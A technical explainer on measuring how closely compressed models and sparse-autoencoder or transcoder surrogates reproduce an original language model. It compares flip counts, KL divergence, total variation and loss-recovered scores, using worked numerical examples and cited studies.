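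### Why KL divergence can't rank copies that are close to the original

Counting flips requires running a full benchmark on every copy. People choosing between compressed versions of a model often use the KL divergence between each version's next-token probabilities and the original's instead, because it takes less computation. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested whether a lower KL divergence predicts a higher benchmark score. They compared 28 compressed versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general-purpose model, and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model, with the 16-bit originals. They measured KL divergence mainly on Wikipedia text and used benchmarks covering coding, mathematics, instruction following, tool use and general knowledge.

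They split flips into improvements, where only the compressed version is right, and regressions, where only the original is right. If N is the number of prompts, V is the number of flips and f is the share of flips that are improvements, then:

compressed version's score = original's score + V(2f − 1)/N

This follows from subtracting the regressions, (1 − f)V, from the improvements, fV. It is exact when every prompt has equal weight and is scored pass or fail, and approximate for benchmarks that weight categories differently.

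Suppose the original passes 700 of 1,000 prompts. Version A has 20 improvements and 20 regressions, so its score is still 70%. The number of changed results, V, is 40, and the fraction of them that are improvements, f, is 0.5. Version B has 60 improvements and 50 regressions, so V is 110, f is about 0.55 and its score is 71%. Version A is closer to the original even though version B scores higher.

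Nikolić and colleagues found that KL divergence correlated closely with V but much less reliably with f. The table gives rank correlations, which range from −1 (one quantity always falls as the other rises) to 1 (the two always rise together).

| Correlation of KL divergence with | Qwen, all 28 | Qwen, closest 17 | Devstral, all 41 | Devstral, closest 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | −0.72 | 0.00 | −0.86 | −0.24 |
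| Number of flips | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Share of flips that are improvements | −0.70 | −0.14 | −0.86 | −0.41 |

Across all versions, a higher KL divergence usually went with a lower score. This was mostly due to heavily compressed versions, which had many flips, most of them regressions. Among the versions closest to the original, KL divergence had no statistically significant relationship with the score. The highest-scoring of the 28 Qwen versions had a KL divergence of 0.050, about six times that of the version closest to the original. (ByteShape, the company where Nikolić and colleagues work, made this version.)

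Other measures did no better. Nikolić and colleagues tried 14 variants, including the agreement rate on the top token, and none correlated significantly with the score among the closest versions. When only one of two compressed versions solved a coding problem, it was the one with the lower KL divergence on that problem only 42% to 49% of the time. But on one set of visual mathematics problems, KL divergence still had a correlation of −0.51 with the score among the closest Qwen versions.

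The true correlation among close versions may not be zero. The 95% confidence intervals run from −0.53 to 0.54 for Qwen and from −0.63 to 0.33 for Devstral. Nikolić and colleagues also chose the cutoff for "close" so that the correlation below it was not significant, so the lack of significance partly results from that choice. When they instead selected versions that kept at least 99% of the original's score, the correlations were −0.07 and −0.23. But those versions have such similar scores that there is little variation for KL divergence to predict.

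The scores of close versions can also be unstable. Singh compared two compression methods that each use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Drawing a different sample changed which method scored higher in five of eight comparisons.

KL divergence can still be a good measure of distance even if its correlation with quality is zero. It rises whether the copy moves towards the right answer or away from it, so it can't show whether a change is an improvement. That matters when choosing the best model to deploy, but for a faithful surrogate both kinds of change are failures to copy. KL divergence rose with the number of flips in both sets of models. The relationship was looser for the closest Devstral versions, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.88, so KL divergence on Wikipedia text may be only a rough guide to how many benchmark answers will change.

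A high KL divergence is a good reason to reject a copy as badly damaged. Choosing the best of several close copies requires running the benchmark, and measuring how many of the original's answers each copy preserves requires comparing its answers with the original's.

### Counting every kind of change

Counting changed predictions starts with running both models on the same questions, with identical prompts and scoring rules, and saving every answer. Small differences in scoring can affect the results more than compression does. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting a model's final answer from its output, the model's measured accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 23% to 57%.

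The next step is a two-by-two table of correct and incorrect answers. These invented results are for 1,000 questions with four options each:

| | Surrogate correct | Surrogate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original correct | 660 | 40 | 700 |
| Original wrong | 38 | 262 | 300 |
| Total | 698 | 302 | 1,000 |

The accuracies are 70.0% and 69.8%. There are 40 regressions and 38 improvements, so the flip rate is 7.8%.

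The table doesn't show whether the models gave the same answer to the 262 questions that both got wrong, so the analyst has to compare the saved answers. Suppose they match on 222 and differ on the other 40. Then 78 + 40 = 118 predictions changed, and the agreement rate is 88.2%. The surrogate reproduces 660 of the original's 700 correct answers (94%) but only 222 of its 300 mistakes (74%), which can't be calculated from the accuracies or the flip rate.

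Dutta and colleagues leave changes from one wrong answer to another out of their flip counts, arguing that users may care less about them. That reason doesn't apply to fidelity, since a different wrong answer is still a failure to copy the original. They also argue that differences in wording would inflate the count on tasks with free-form answers. This is a real problem, but an analyst can reduce it by extracting the final answers and putting them in a standard form, so that "0.5" and "1/2" match. Questions with only two options have just one wrong answer, so these changes can't occur.

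Counting changes from one wrong answer to another raises the share of changed MMLU answers from 6.5% to 10.0% for the 4-bit version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The term "flips" can be ambiguous, so it's worth checking which count a paper reports. Dutta and colleagues' appendix gives a flip rate of 8.1% in one passage for the 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter model, but that figure includes changes between wrong answers. Without them, the rate is 5.65%.

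A claim that the surrogate is as accurate as the original needs a separate test. Singh recommends deciding in advance how large a difference in accuracy would be acceptable, then checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. When the difference is small, the interval is approximately the observed difference plus or minus 1.645 × √(flip rate / number of questions). Singh audited 16 published claims of equivalence and found none with a margin stated in advance.

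In the example, the surrogate's accuracy is 0.2 percentage points lower, and the interval runs from 1.65 points lower to 1.25 points higher. With a margin of 2 points in either direction, the surrogate passes the test, even though its answers differ from the original's on nearly one question in eight.

The flip rate also determines how many questions the test needs. For an 80% chance of passing when the true accuracies are equal, the test needs about 8.56 × flip rate / margin² questions, with both written as fractions. That is about 1,670 questions for the example's flip rate of 7.8% and margin of 2 points. For MMLU, where the median flip rate in Singh's records was 14%, it is about 3,000 at the same margin. Singh's figure for MMLU is 2,164, which would give only about a 60% chance of passing.

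## Comparing output probabilities with KL divergence and total variation

Researchers mostly use KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence or total variation to measure how much the surrogate's output probabilities differ from the original model's, which can't be determined by counting changed predictions.

### What each measure penalizes

For each class or token, let p be the original's probability and q the surrogate's. Forward KL divergence is a sum over all classes or tokens, in nats:

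KL(original ‖ surrogate) = sum of p × ln(p/q)

KL divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. Because p weights each term, the penalty is largest when the surrogate gives a very low probability to a token that has a high probability under the original. If the surrogate gives such a token a probability of 0, the divergence is infinite.

Reverse KL swaps the two models, giving the sum of q × ln(q/p). It is large when the surrogate gives substantial probability to tokens that have almost none under the original. Fidelity studies mostly report forward KL, which gives the most weight to the tokens that are most probable under the original.

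Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric between the two models. It averages their probabilities into a mixture, m = (p + q)/2, computes the KL divergence from each model to the mixture, and averages the two results. The mixture is positive wherever either model's probability is positive, so the result is always finite. Its maximum is ln 2 (about 0.69) nats, or 1 bit with base-2 logarithms.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It counts a drop from 0.50 to 0.49 the same as a drop from 0.01 to 0. A drop in a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.000001 adds about 0.001 to total variation but about 0.007 nats to forward KL. KL is therefore better for someone who cares about rare tokens.

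Here are two invented cases with two options each:

| | Near-tie | Confident original |
|---|---|---|
| Original's probabilities | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.99, 0.01 |
| Surrogate's probabilities | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| Does the prediction change? | Yes | No |
| Forward KL (nats) | 0.0008 | 0.459 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0.0008 | 1.175 |
| Jensen-Shannon (nats) | 0.0002 | 0.143 |
| Total variation | 0.02 | 0.39 |

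For the near-tie, forward KL is 0.51 × ln(0.51/0.49) + 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.51) = 0.0204 − 0.0196 = 0.0008. For the confident original, it is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.60) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.40) = 0.496 − 0.037 = 0.459.

Forward KL is more than 500 times larger in the case where the prediction stays the same. That is reasonable, because someone sampling answers from the surrogate would get the second option 40% of the time instead of 1%. But it means the divergence on a single input doesn't show whether the prediction changed.

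The second case also shows why direction matters. If the original's probabilities were (0.60, 0.40) and the surrogate's were (0.99, 0.01), forward KL would be 1.175 instead of 0.459. In this example, forward KL penalizes an overconfident surrogate more than twice as heavily as an underconfident one, while the other two measures give both the same score.

### Averages and tails

Most reports give the mean KL over many tokens, which can hide a few very large differences. If one token in 1,000 has a KL of 5 nats and the rest have a KL of 0, the mean is only 0.005 nats. A surrogate with a KL of 0.005 nats on every token has the same mean but no large differences. If the original gives a probability of nearly 100% to a token, such as a digit in a calculation or the word "not", a KL of 5 nats means that the surrogate gives that token a probability of about 0.7%.

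Reporting upper quantiles helps if they are high enough. In this example even the 99th percentile is 0, so only the maximum or a quantile above 99.9% shows the problem. Estimating such quantiles requires a large sample, since only 100 of 100,000 tokens lie above the 99.9th percentile.

llama.cpp's *Perplexity*, a guide to the testing tool in a popular program for running language models, gives real figures for a 4-bit version of Llama 3 8B on Wikipedia text. Its mean KL from the 16-bit original is 0.031 nats, and the two models have the same top token at 91.9% of positions. The median change in the probability of the actual next token is only −0.02 percentage points. But for the worst-affected token in every 1,000, the probability falls by 56 points or more, while at the other extreme it rises by 27 points or more. The guide treats this kind of asymmetry as a sign that compression has made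 the model worse at prediction, rather than just adding noise.

Averages can also hide differences between prompts. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) compares an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a version stored at 5.7 bits per weight, which it classifies as lossless in distribution. The two models' most likely tokens differed at 124 of 6,531 positions, or 1.9%, but the share for individual prompts ranged from 0.4% to 3.9%.

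Plotting each token's KL against the entropy of the original's distribution, as *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026) does, shows where the large values occur. Entropy is high when the original spreads its probability over many tokens, so a large KL at low entropy means that the surrogate has failed to reproduce a confident prediction.

### Converting a divergence into changed predictions

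A divergence would be easier to interpret if it implied a specific number of changed predictions. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested whether it does, using 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The alterations included several kinds of quantization and pruning, removing whole layers, and adding random noise to the weights. The test texts were mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and Wikipedia passages.

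Felicio used teacher forcing, which means scoring both models on the same fixed text so that neither model's choices affect later tokens. At every position, Felicio recorded KL, total variation and whether the top token changed. (Felicio calls these changes "flips", but they are changed predictions, not correctness flips.)

The share of changed predictions was close to the mean total variation. The median ratio of the first to the second was 1.05, and 95% of copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. A mean total variation of 0.04 therefore suggests that about 4.2% of predictions changed, and probably between 3.6% and 5.2%.

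KL has to be converted to estimate the share of predictions that changed. For a given model and text, that share was roughly proportional to the square root of the mean KL, but the multiplier ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and texts. A mean KL of 0.01, whose square root is 0.1, could mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of predictions changed.

To see how much this matters in practice, Felicio compared pairs of copies whose shares of changed predictions differed by at least 10%, and counted how often each measure gave the lower divergence to the copy with more changes:

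| Pairs compared | Misordered by KL | Misordered by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model and text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Across models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL is therefore a sound way to rank copies of the same model on the same text, but it is much less reliable for comparing figures from two reports that used different texts.

### Why the square root appears

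The square root follows from how KL behaves when two distributions are close:

1. Suppose compression adds a small amount εu to each token's logit, where u varies between tokens and ε sets the overall size of the change. The surrogate's probability for a token is then q = p × e^(εu) / S, where S is the sum of p × e^(εu) over all tokens.
2. It follows that ln(p/q) = ln S − εu. Averaging this with weights p gives the forward KL, which is ln S − ε × mean(u).
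3. For small ε, ln S is approximately ε × mean(u) + ½ε² × variance(u). The terms in ε cancel, which leaves KL ≈ ½ε² × variance(u).
4. The gap between the top two logits changes by ε times the difference between their values of u, so this change is proportional to ε, not ε².
5. A prediction changes if the gap shifts towards the runner-up by more than its original size. Suppose that ρ is the share of positions per nat of gap, near a gap of 0. A shift of size d is then large enough to change a share ρd of predictions, but only about half of the shifts go towards the runner-up, so ρd/2 of predictions change.

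The share of changed predictions is proportional to d, which is proportional to ε and therefore to the square root of KL. Doubling the size of the logit changes doubles the number of changed predictions and quadruples KL. In step 5, for example, if ρ is 0.2 per nat and the gap typically shifts by 0.1 nats, about 1% of predictions change.

The data fit this square-root relationship well but not perfectly. Across models and texts, the best-fitting power of KL ranged from 0.46 to 0.58. Above a KL of about 0.25 nats, the square root increasingly underestimates the number of changes.

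For small ε, each probability changes by about ε × p × (u − mean(u)), so total variation is proportional to ε without taking a square root. The number of changed predictions is also proportional to ε, which explains why the ratio between the two is stable, but not why it is close to 1.

A simplified case with only two tokens explains the value. If the gap between their logits is g, the top token's probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−g)). A small shift d in the gap changes p by about p(1 − p)d, which is the total variation at that position. Since p(1 − p) is the slope of p against g, its integral over all gaps from 0 upward is the rise in p from 0.5 to 1, which is 0.5. If the density of positions is ρ per nat at every gap size, the mean total variation is 0.5ρd. This equals the share of changed predictions from step 5, so the ratio is 1.

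Real models differ from this case in two ways. Large gaps are less common than small ones, which raises the ratio. Tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which lowers the ratio. Felicio found that these effects mostly offset each other, with ratios ranging from 1.00 on mathematics problems to 1.21 on Wikipedia text.

### Why KL values are hard to compare across texts

The square root applies to each token's KL separately, but reports give KL averaged over tokens. Suppose one surrogate has a KL of 0.01 on every token, and another has a KL of 0.25 on 4% of tokens and 0 on the rest. Both have a mean KL of 0.01, but the average square root is 0.1 for the first and 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 for the second. With Felicio's typical conversion of about 0.5 changed predictions per unit of average square root, about 5% of predictions change for the first surrogate and 1% for the second.

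Felicio measured this effect by dividing the average of the square roots of each token's KL by the square root of the average KL. This ratio is 1 if every token has the same KL, and it falls as the divergence is concentrated in fewer tokens. It was 0.38 on mathematics problems, where the models usually put nearly all the probability on one token, and 0.75 on Wikipedia text, where uncertainty is more widespread. The ratio accounted for 70% of the variation in KL's multiplier. Taking the square root at each token before averaging avoids the problem, but published reports rarely do this.

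A KL figure is also hard to interpret without knowing the text, the unit and the estimation method. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, report a median KL of 0.44 bits per byte between models and their 8-bit versions. At about four bytes per token, that is roughly 1.2 nats per token, about 900 times the 0.0014 nats that llama.cpp gives for an 8-bit Llama 3 8B. The two figures come from different models, texts and compression software, and they were also estimated differently. Kishino and colleagues estimate KL from how much the gap between two models' log-probabilities varies across 10,000 whole texts, not by comparing next-token distributions.

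### A guaranteed limit on changed predictions

The ratio near 1 is an empirical observation about compressed models and need not always hold. Felicio also proves a weaker statement that does always hold. Suppose the original's top token, A, differs from the surrogate's, B. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities that the original and the surrogate, respectively, assign to token x.

The original's margin is the difference between its two highest probabilities, so it is at most p(A) − p(B). Because the surrogate prefers B, q(B) is at least q(A). Therefore:

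margin ≤ p(A) − p(B) ≤ [p(A) − q(A)] + [q(B) − p(B)]

The first bracket is how much probability A loses. The losses across all tokens add up to the total variation, so this bracket can't exceed it. The second bracket is how much probability B gains, and the same argument applies to gains. The margin is therefore at most twice the total variation, so a prediction can change only if the total variation at that position is at least half the original's margin.

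The confident original above has a margin of 0.98, so changing its prediction would take a total variation of at least 0.49, and the actual total variation was 0.39. The near-tie has a margin of 0.02, so a total variation of 0.01 is enough.

The result extends to averages. Choose any threshold h. Positions with a margin below h might all change. Where the margin is at least h, a change requires a total variation of at least h/2, and the share of positions that reach this level can't exceed the mean total variation divided by h/2. So:

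share of changed predictions ≤ share of positions with margin below h + 2 × mean total variation / h

Suppose the mean total variation is 0.02 and 10% of positions have a margin below 0.4. The limit is then 10% + 0.04/0.4 = 20%, whereas multiplying the mean by the typical ratio of 1.05 gives an estimate of about 2.1%. Felicio's copies were also far below the limit, at a median of 16% of it. The formula is useful as a guarantee, but it gives a poor estimate.

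### Predictions that failed, and the limits of scope

Felicio tested these findings twice by recording predictions before generating the data. The first test used Python code, a new kind of text, with eight of the original models. Two predictions held for all eight: the power of KL stayed near 0.5, and the ratio of changed predictions to total variation was between 0.98 and 1.05. The accepted range for the ratio was wide, from 0.76 to 1.29, so the narrow spread of the results is better evidence than the fact that they fell within that range.

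The other three predictions, all involving KL, did badly:

| Prediction for code | Models that passed |
|---|---|
| Each type of alteration stays within 5.5% of a shared KL curve | 0 of 8 |
| KL's multiplier is within 15% of the predicted value | 3 of 8 |
| The per-token conversion between total variation and the square root of KL stays in its earlier range | 4 of 8 |

The test of the shared curve was so strict that only 38% of the original model-text pairs would have passed it. Still, the typical deviation from the curve rose from 2.4% on the original texts to 7.5% on code. When Felicio repeated the comparison with total variation, the deviation on code was 2.7%, but this analysis was not planned in advance.

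The second test used three new models and included released compressed versions and working compression software, whereas the main study simulated compression. The ratio stayed between 0.89 and 1.29 for 37 of the 38 compressed versions. But on code, the median ratio fell below the predicted minimum of 0.99 for Granite (0.987) and Mistral-Nemo (0.905). Mistral-Nemo's ratios also varied more than predicted on code and Wikipedia text. When Felicio used one text to predict the number of changes on another, total variation had a median error of 9.5% to 15.6%, depending on the model. The target was 10%, which Mistral-Nemo missed. KL's errors were 34% to 53%.

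These results cover language models altered after training, with a mean KL between 0.001 and about 2 nats. Felicio did not test distilled copies or fine-tuned models. The explanation for the ratio assumes that the alteration shifts logits roughly as random noise would, and even layer removal partly departs from this. A transcoder or a distilled copy might make systematic errors, so the ratio of 1.05 is only a starting guess for such surrogates. Counting the changed predictions is better for anyone who can run both models on the relevant text, and it takes no more computation than measuring a divergence.

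Models with the same KL divergence from the original can also differ in how much accuracy they lose. Felicio compared two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B on mathematics problems. Both had a KL of 0.10 nats and nearly the same share of changed predictions. The version pruned by removing the smallest weights lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy. The version pruned with Wanda, a method that selects weights by both their size and the strength of their inputs, gained 4.8 points.

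### Total variation and changed answers

In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) evaluated quantized models with total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence. They preferred these to KL because both are symmetric and have an upper limit, whereas mismatches on very unlikely tokens can dominate KL. They compared the full next-token distributions at the end of each prompt, testing all 120 combinations of five models, four benchmarks and six levels of precision.

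Both measures generally rose with stronger compression, even where accuracy barely changed. For Teuken-7B on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, one 4-bit format lowered accuracy from 68.9% to 68.7%, but its total variation was 0.560. Another 4-bit format, which stores sensitive parts of the model more precisely, had a total variation of 0.136. The shares of correctness flips were much closer, at 4.8% for the first format and 3.4% for the second.

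The paper's full results include much larger mismatches between total variation and changed answers:

| Model and test | Total variation | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit, CausalBench | 0.030 | 78.5% |
| Teuken-7B, 4-bit, PIQA | 0.560 | 4.8% |
| Gemma-2B, 2-bit, BoolQ | 0.270 | 0.0% |

These results are compatible with Felicio's ratio because the two columns measure different things. Felicio compared total variation with changes in the top token at the same position. Qamar and colleagues chose each model's answer by scoring the complete answer options, but measured total variation over every token that could follow the prompt. If the answer options account for only a small part of that probability, a small shift can change which option scores highest.

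The accuracy and F1 scores for Mistral-7B imply that the original gave the positive answer to about 21% of questions, while the compressed version gave it to nearly all of them. Gemma-2B gave the same answer to every BoolQ question before and after compression, so large changes in its probabilities did not change its answers.

Grouping tokens into answers before comparing the models makes the measure reflect the task more closely. Qamar and colleagues prove that grouping can never increase total variation or Jensen-Shannon divergence. If a surrogate moves 0.1 of probability from "Yes" to "yes", total variation is 0.1 over tokens but 0 over answers, because the loss and the gain cancel within the group. A high value over the full vocabulary can therefore include many differences that don't matter for the task. Even when the value over answers is low, the models can still favor different answers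 if two options are nearly tied.

### Truncation, ties, temperature and rounding

Storing full distributions takes a lot of space. For a model with a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, Nikolić and colleagues put the full distribution at about 485 KB per position, compared with 480 bytes for the top 60 tokens. Many measurements therefore use only the most likely tokens, and the results depend on how they treat the rest.

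Felicio kept the original's top 64 tokens and merged all the others into one category. Like any grouping, this can lower KL and total variation but never raise them. The values over the full vocabulary were usually higher by 0.3% for KL and 0.1% for total variation, but for one measurement in 20 they were higher by at least 11% for KL and 7% for total variation.

In their truncated version, Nikolić and colleagues instead rescaled each model's own top tokens to add up to 1. If one of the original's top tokens is missing from the surrogate's list, its rescaled probability in the surrogate is 0 and KL would be infinite, so they set its log-probability to −10. For a token with a rescaled probability of 0.2 in the original, this adds 0.2 × (ln 0.2 + 10) = 1.68 nats to KL. A floor of −20 would add 3.68 nats, so results are comparable only if they use the same floor and number of tokens. Rescaling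 can also hide a difference in the top tokens' total probability. If both models have the same top 60 tokens in the same proportions, KL is 0 even if those tokens add up to 0.9 in the original and 0.5 in the surrogate.

Ties for the top token are a problem when models run at low numerical precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, Felicio's logits could take only values 0.0625 to 0.25 apart, so the top two tokens were tied at a median of 1.2% of positions, and at up to 6.2% for some models and texts. An arbitrary rule then picks the top token, and a tiny disturbance can change it. For copies very close to the original, ties accounted for most of the changed predictions. Computing the final layer in 32-bit precision removes most of these ties.

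Temperature divides all the logits before softmax. It doesn't affect which token is on top, but it changes every divergence. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 raises total variation from 0.02 to 0.08 in the near-tie above and lowers it from 0.39 to 0.16 in the example with the confident original. As the temperature approaches 0, total variation approaches 1 where the prediction changed and 0 where it did not. Both models need the same temperature, and the report should give its value, which is usually 1.

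Rounding errors matter most for the best surrogates, because KL is then a small difference between larger numbers. In the near-tie, KL was 0.0204 − 0.0196, so a 1% error in either term would change the result by about 25%. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, measured this effect in the PyTorch programming library. For two 8-bit copies of a small Qwen model, PyTorch's standard KL function understated the mean KL by 19.0% and 4.4%, and gave impossible negative values for 30.2% and 12.3% of tokens.

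Replacing negative values with 0, as is usually advised, leaves the errors in the positive values. Correcting the function wasn't enough either, because its 16-bit input probabilities had already lost too much precision. Yang and colleagues removed the errors by computing KL directly from the logits, with a formula that adds up only non-negative terms. The problem can also affect researchers who measure the effect of removing one small part of a network. In three tests on GPT-2 models, 19% to 59% of the KL scores for individual connections were negative or wrong by more than 10%, even at 32-bit precision, although the ranking of the most important connections hardly changed.

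Comparing the original with an equivalent copy shows how small a divergence is worth interpreting. When llama.cpp's developers compared Llama 3 8B in two 16-bit formats, the mean KL was 0.000025 nats and the top token differed at 0.26% of positions. Saving the outputs can add more noise. In another set of the developers' results, rounding the original's logits to save disk space alone produced a mean KL of 0.00055 nats, about 40% of the value they reported for the 8-bit version.

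## Measuring the loss recovered when a component is replaced

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder or transcoder by splicing it into the network in place of a component and measuring how much worse the network then predicts text. Removing the component altogether raises the loss, and the usual score, loss recovered, is the share of that increase that the surrogate avoids.

### Three runs and a ratio

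*Beyond Redundancy* (2025) sets out the calculation as three runs of the network over the same text:

1. Run the network intact and record its average cross-entropy loss.
2. Run it with the surrogate's output in place of the component's activations.
3. Run it with zeros in place of those activations, which is called zero ablation.

Then:

loss recovered = (zeroed loss − spliced loss) / (zeroed loss − intact loss)

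A score of 100% means the spliced network has the same loss as the intact one. A score of 0% means the surrogate is no better than replacing the component's output with zeros, and a negative score means it is worse. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a typical setup, with 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each from a large public text collection, none of them overlapping with the autoencoder's training text.

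Suppose that the intact network has a loss of 2 nats, the zeroed network 13 and the spliced network 3. Loss recovered is (13 − 3)/(13 − 2) = 10/11, or 91%, which is high even though splicing raised the loss by 1 nat. The geometric mean of the probabilities given to the true next token has fallen from e^(−2), or 13.5%, to e^(−3), or 5.0%. A different, much weaker language model with a loss of 3 nats on this text would also score 91%, even if it had nothing else in common with the original.

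### How the baseline sets the score

The zeroed loss depends heavily on which component the researcher removes. Many autoencoders reconstruct the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds its output to. Replacing this total with zeros halfway through the network erases everything the network has computed about the text so far. A single attention layer or multi-layer perceptron adds only one contribution to the total, and removing it often raises the loss only a little.

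Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give all three losses for hundreds of splices, which makes the effect easy to see. These four are for Gemma-7B, an open model from Google with an intact loss of 2.543 nats on their test text:

| Component | Zeroed loss | Spliced loss | Increase over intact | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
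| Residual stream, layer 13 | 30.359 | 3.015 | 0.472 | 98.3% |
| Perceptron, layer 27 | 26.111 | 3.923 | 1.381 | 94.1% |
| Attention, layer 13 | 2.557 | 2.546 | 0.003 | 76.6% |
| Perceptron, layer 13 | 2.588 | 2.553 | 0.011 | 76.4% |

The surrogate with the highest score raises the loss 44 times as much as the one with the lowest. Its score is high because zeroing the residual stream at layer 13 raises the loss so much. Zeroing it after the last layer gives every token the same probability, which for Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens means a loss of 12.45 nats. Zeroing it at layer 13 gives a loss of 30.36 nats, far worse than random guessing, so the network must be concentrating its probability on wrong tokens. With random guessing as the baseline, the same surrogate would score 95.2% instead of 98.3%.

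Mean ablation instead replaces the activations with their average over a sample of text. This removes the variation between inputs but keeps the constant part, which later layers have learned to work with. It usually raises the loss less than zero ablation does, so it gives lower scores. If mean ablation produced a loss of 5 nats in the earlier example, loss recovered would be (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or 67%. Many papers still use zero ablation, partly because researchers who use mean ablation have to state which text the average came from, and partly because zero ablation makes scores comparable with older ones.

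The choice of baseline doesn't affect which of two surrogates for the same component scores higher, as long as the test text is the same and removing the component raises the loss. Loss recovered then falls linearly as the spliced loss rises, and the baseline only changes the slope. Rajamanoharan and colleagues mainly wanted to compare two autoencoder designs at the same place in the network, and zero ablation is adequate for that. Zero ablation is a poor guide to whether a score of 98% is good, or to which of two components has the better surrogate.

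The raw loss increase requires no baseline. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) calls this figure "splice cost". It is 1 nat in the earlier example and 0.472 nats for Gemma's residual stream. Increases for different components of one network are directly comparable, since they all measure harm to the same predictions. They are harder to compare between networks, because an increase from 4.5 to 5.0 nats makes a weak model slightly weaker, while an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 can undo most of what a strong model gained from training.

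### Converting a loss into pretraining compute

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a scale that takes this into account. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the network. Measured against zero ablation, it recovered 98.2% of the loss. They considered that figure misleading, because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a very poor surrogate can score well. They instead estimated the compute needed to train a language model with the same loss as the spliced network, which was 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4.

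Both figures describe the same splice. GPT-4 is now an old model and autoencoders have changed since, so the 10% says little about current surrogates, but the reason for the gap still applies. Loss falls quickly at the start of training and very slowly near the end. Researchers usually describe this with a power law plus a constant, where the constant is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. Suppose that a network's loss is 1.5 + 0.5 × C^(−0.15), where C is the share of its full training compute. These invented values give a loss of 2 nats at full compute, as in the earlier example, and the last column uses that example's zeroed loss of 13:

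| Share of compute | Loss | Increase | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.05 | 0.05 | 99.5% |
| 10% | 2.21 | 0.21 | 98.1% |
| 1% | 2.50 | 0.50 | 95.5% |
| 0.07% | 3.00 | 1.00 | 90.9% |

The last 0.05 nats of improvement took half of the training compute. With the surrogate that scored 91% in place, this network predicts text no better than it did after less than a thousandth of its training.

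Braun and colleagues report measurements for the small language model whose weights they split into simple pieces. They define pretraining compute recovered as the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it first reached the surrogate's loss. A mask sets how much of each piece the surrogate keeps. A second network estimates how important each piece is for each token, from 0 to 1, and the masks use these estimates in several ways. The last column below applies the formula for loss recovered to their losses, with random guessing among the model's 50,277 tokens (10.83 nats) as the baseline. That column is not from their paper.

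| Amount of each piece kept | Loss | Compute recovered | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All of every piece | 2.72 | 82.4% | 99.9% |
| A random amount between its importance and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% | 98.4% |
| All if its importance is above 0, otherwise none | 2.94 | 11.8% | 97.2% |
| All if its importance is above 0.1, otherwise none | 2.95 | 11.3% | 97.0% |
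| An amount equal to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% | 96.5% |
| All if its importance is above 0.5, otherwise none | 3.02 | 8.0% | 96.2% |

The surrogate that keeps every piece differs from the original only because the pieces don't add up exactly to the original weights. This tiny mismatch raises the loss by about 0.01 nats, which is roughly how much the model improved over the last 18% of its training. An increase of 0.13 nats returns the loss to its level at 27% of training. Loss recovered barely changes in either case. But compute figures near 100% require precise losses. When losses are rounded to two decimals, the gap between 2.71 and 2.72 could be anything from almost 0 to almost 0.02 nats, so a reader couldn't work out from the published losses that the first surrogate matches the model at 82% of its training.

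Which row matters depends on how someone will use the surrogate. Keeping every piece gives the best score but leaves about 10,000 active pieces to understand. The method's appeal is that only about 205 of them are supposed to matter for a typical token. The rows that drop the unimportant pieces test that claim, and they recover 8% to 12% of the compute. Other masks can do worse. Braun and colleagues searched for the masks that changed the output most, without touching the pieces rated as fully important. The KL divergence from the original was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of searching and 25.3 nats after 160.

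### What the compute figure assumes

Converting a loss into compute requires either a record of the original's loss during training or a family of similar models trained with different amounts of compute. Outsiders rarely have either for a commercial model. Smaller models cost much less to train than the original, but fitting a reliable curve to them still takes a lot of work.

The two published versions also differ. Gao and colleagues compared the spliced network with a language model trained to reach the same loss, while Braun and colleagues used a single training run. Developers usually lower the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss. A model partway through a long run tends to have a higher loss than one that completed a shorter run with the same compute. The longer run therefore tends to need more compute to reach a given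 loss, so the single-run method tends to give higher percentages.

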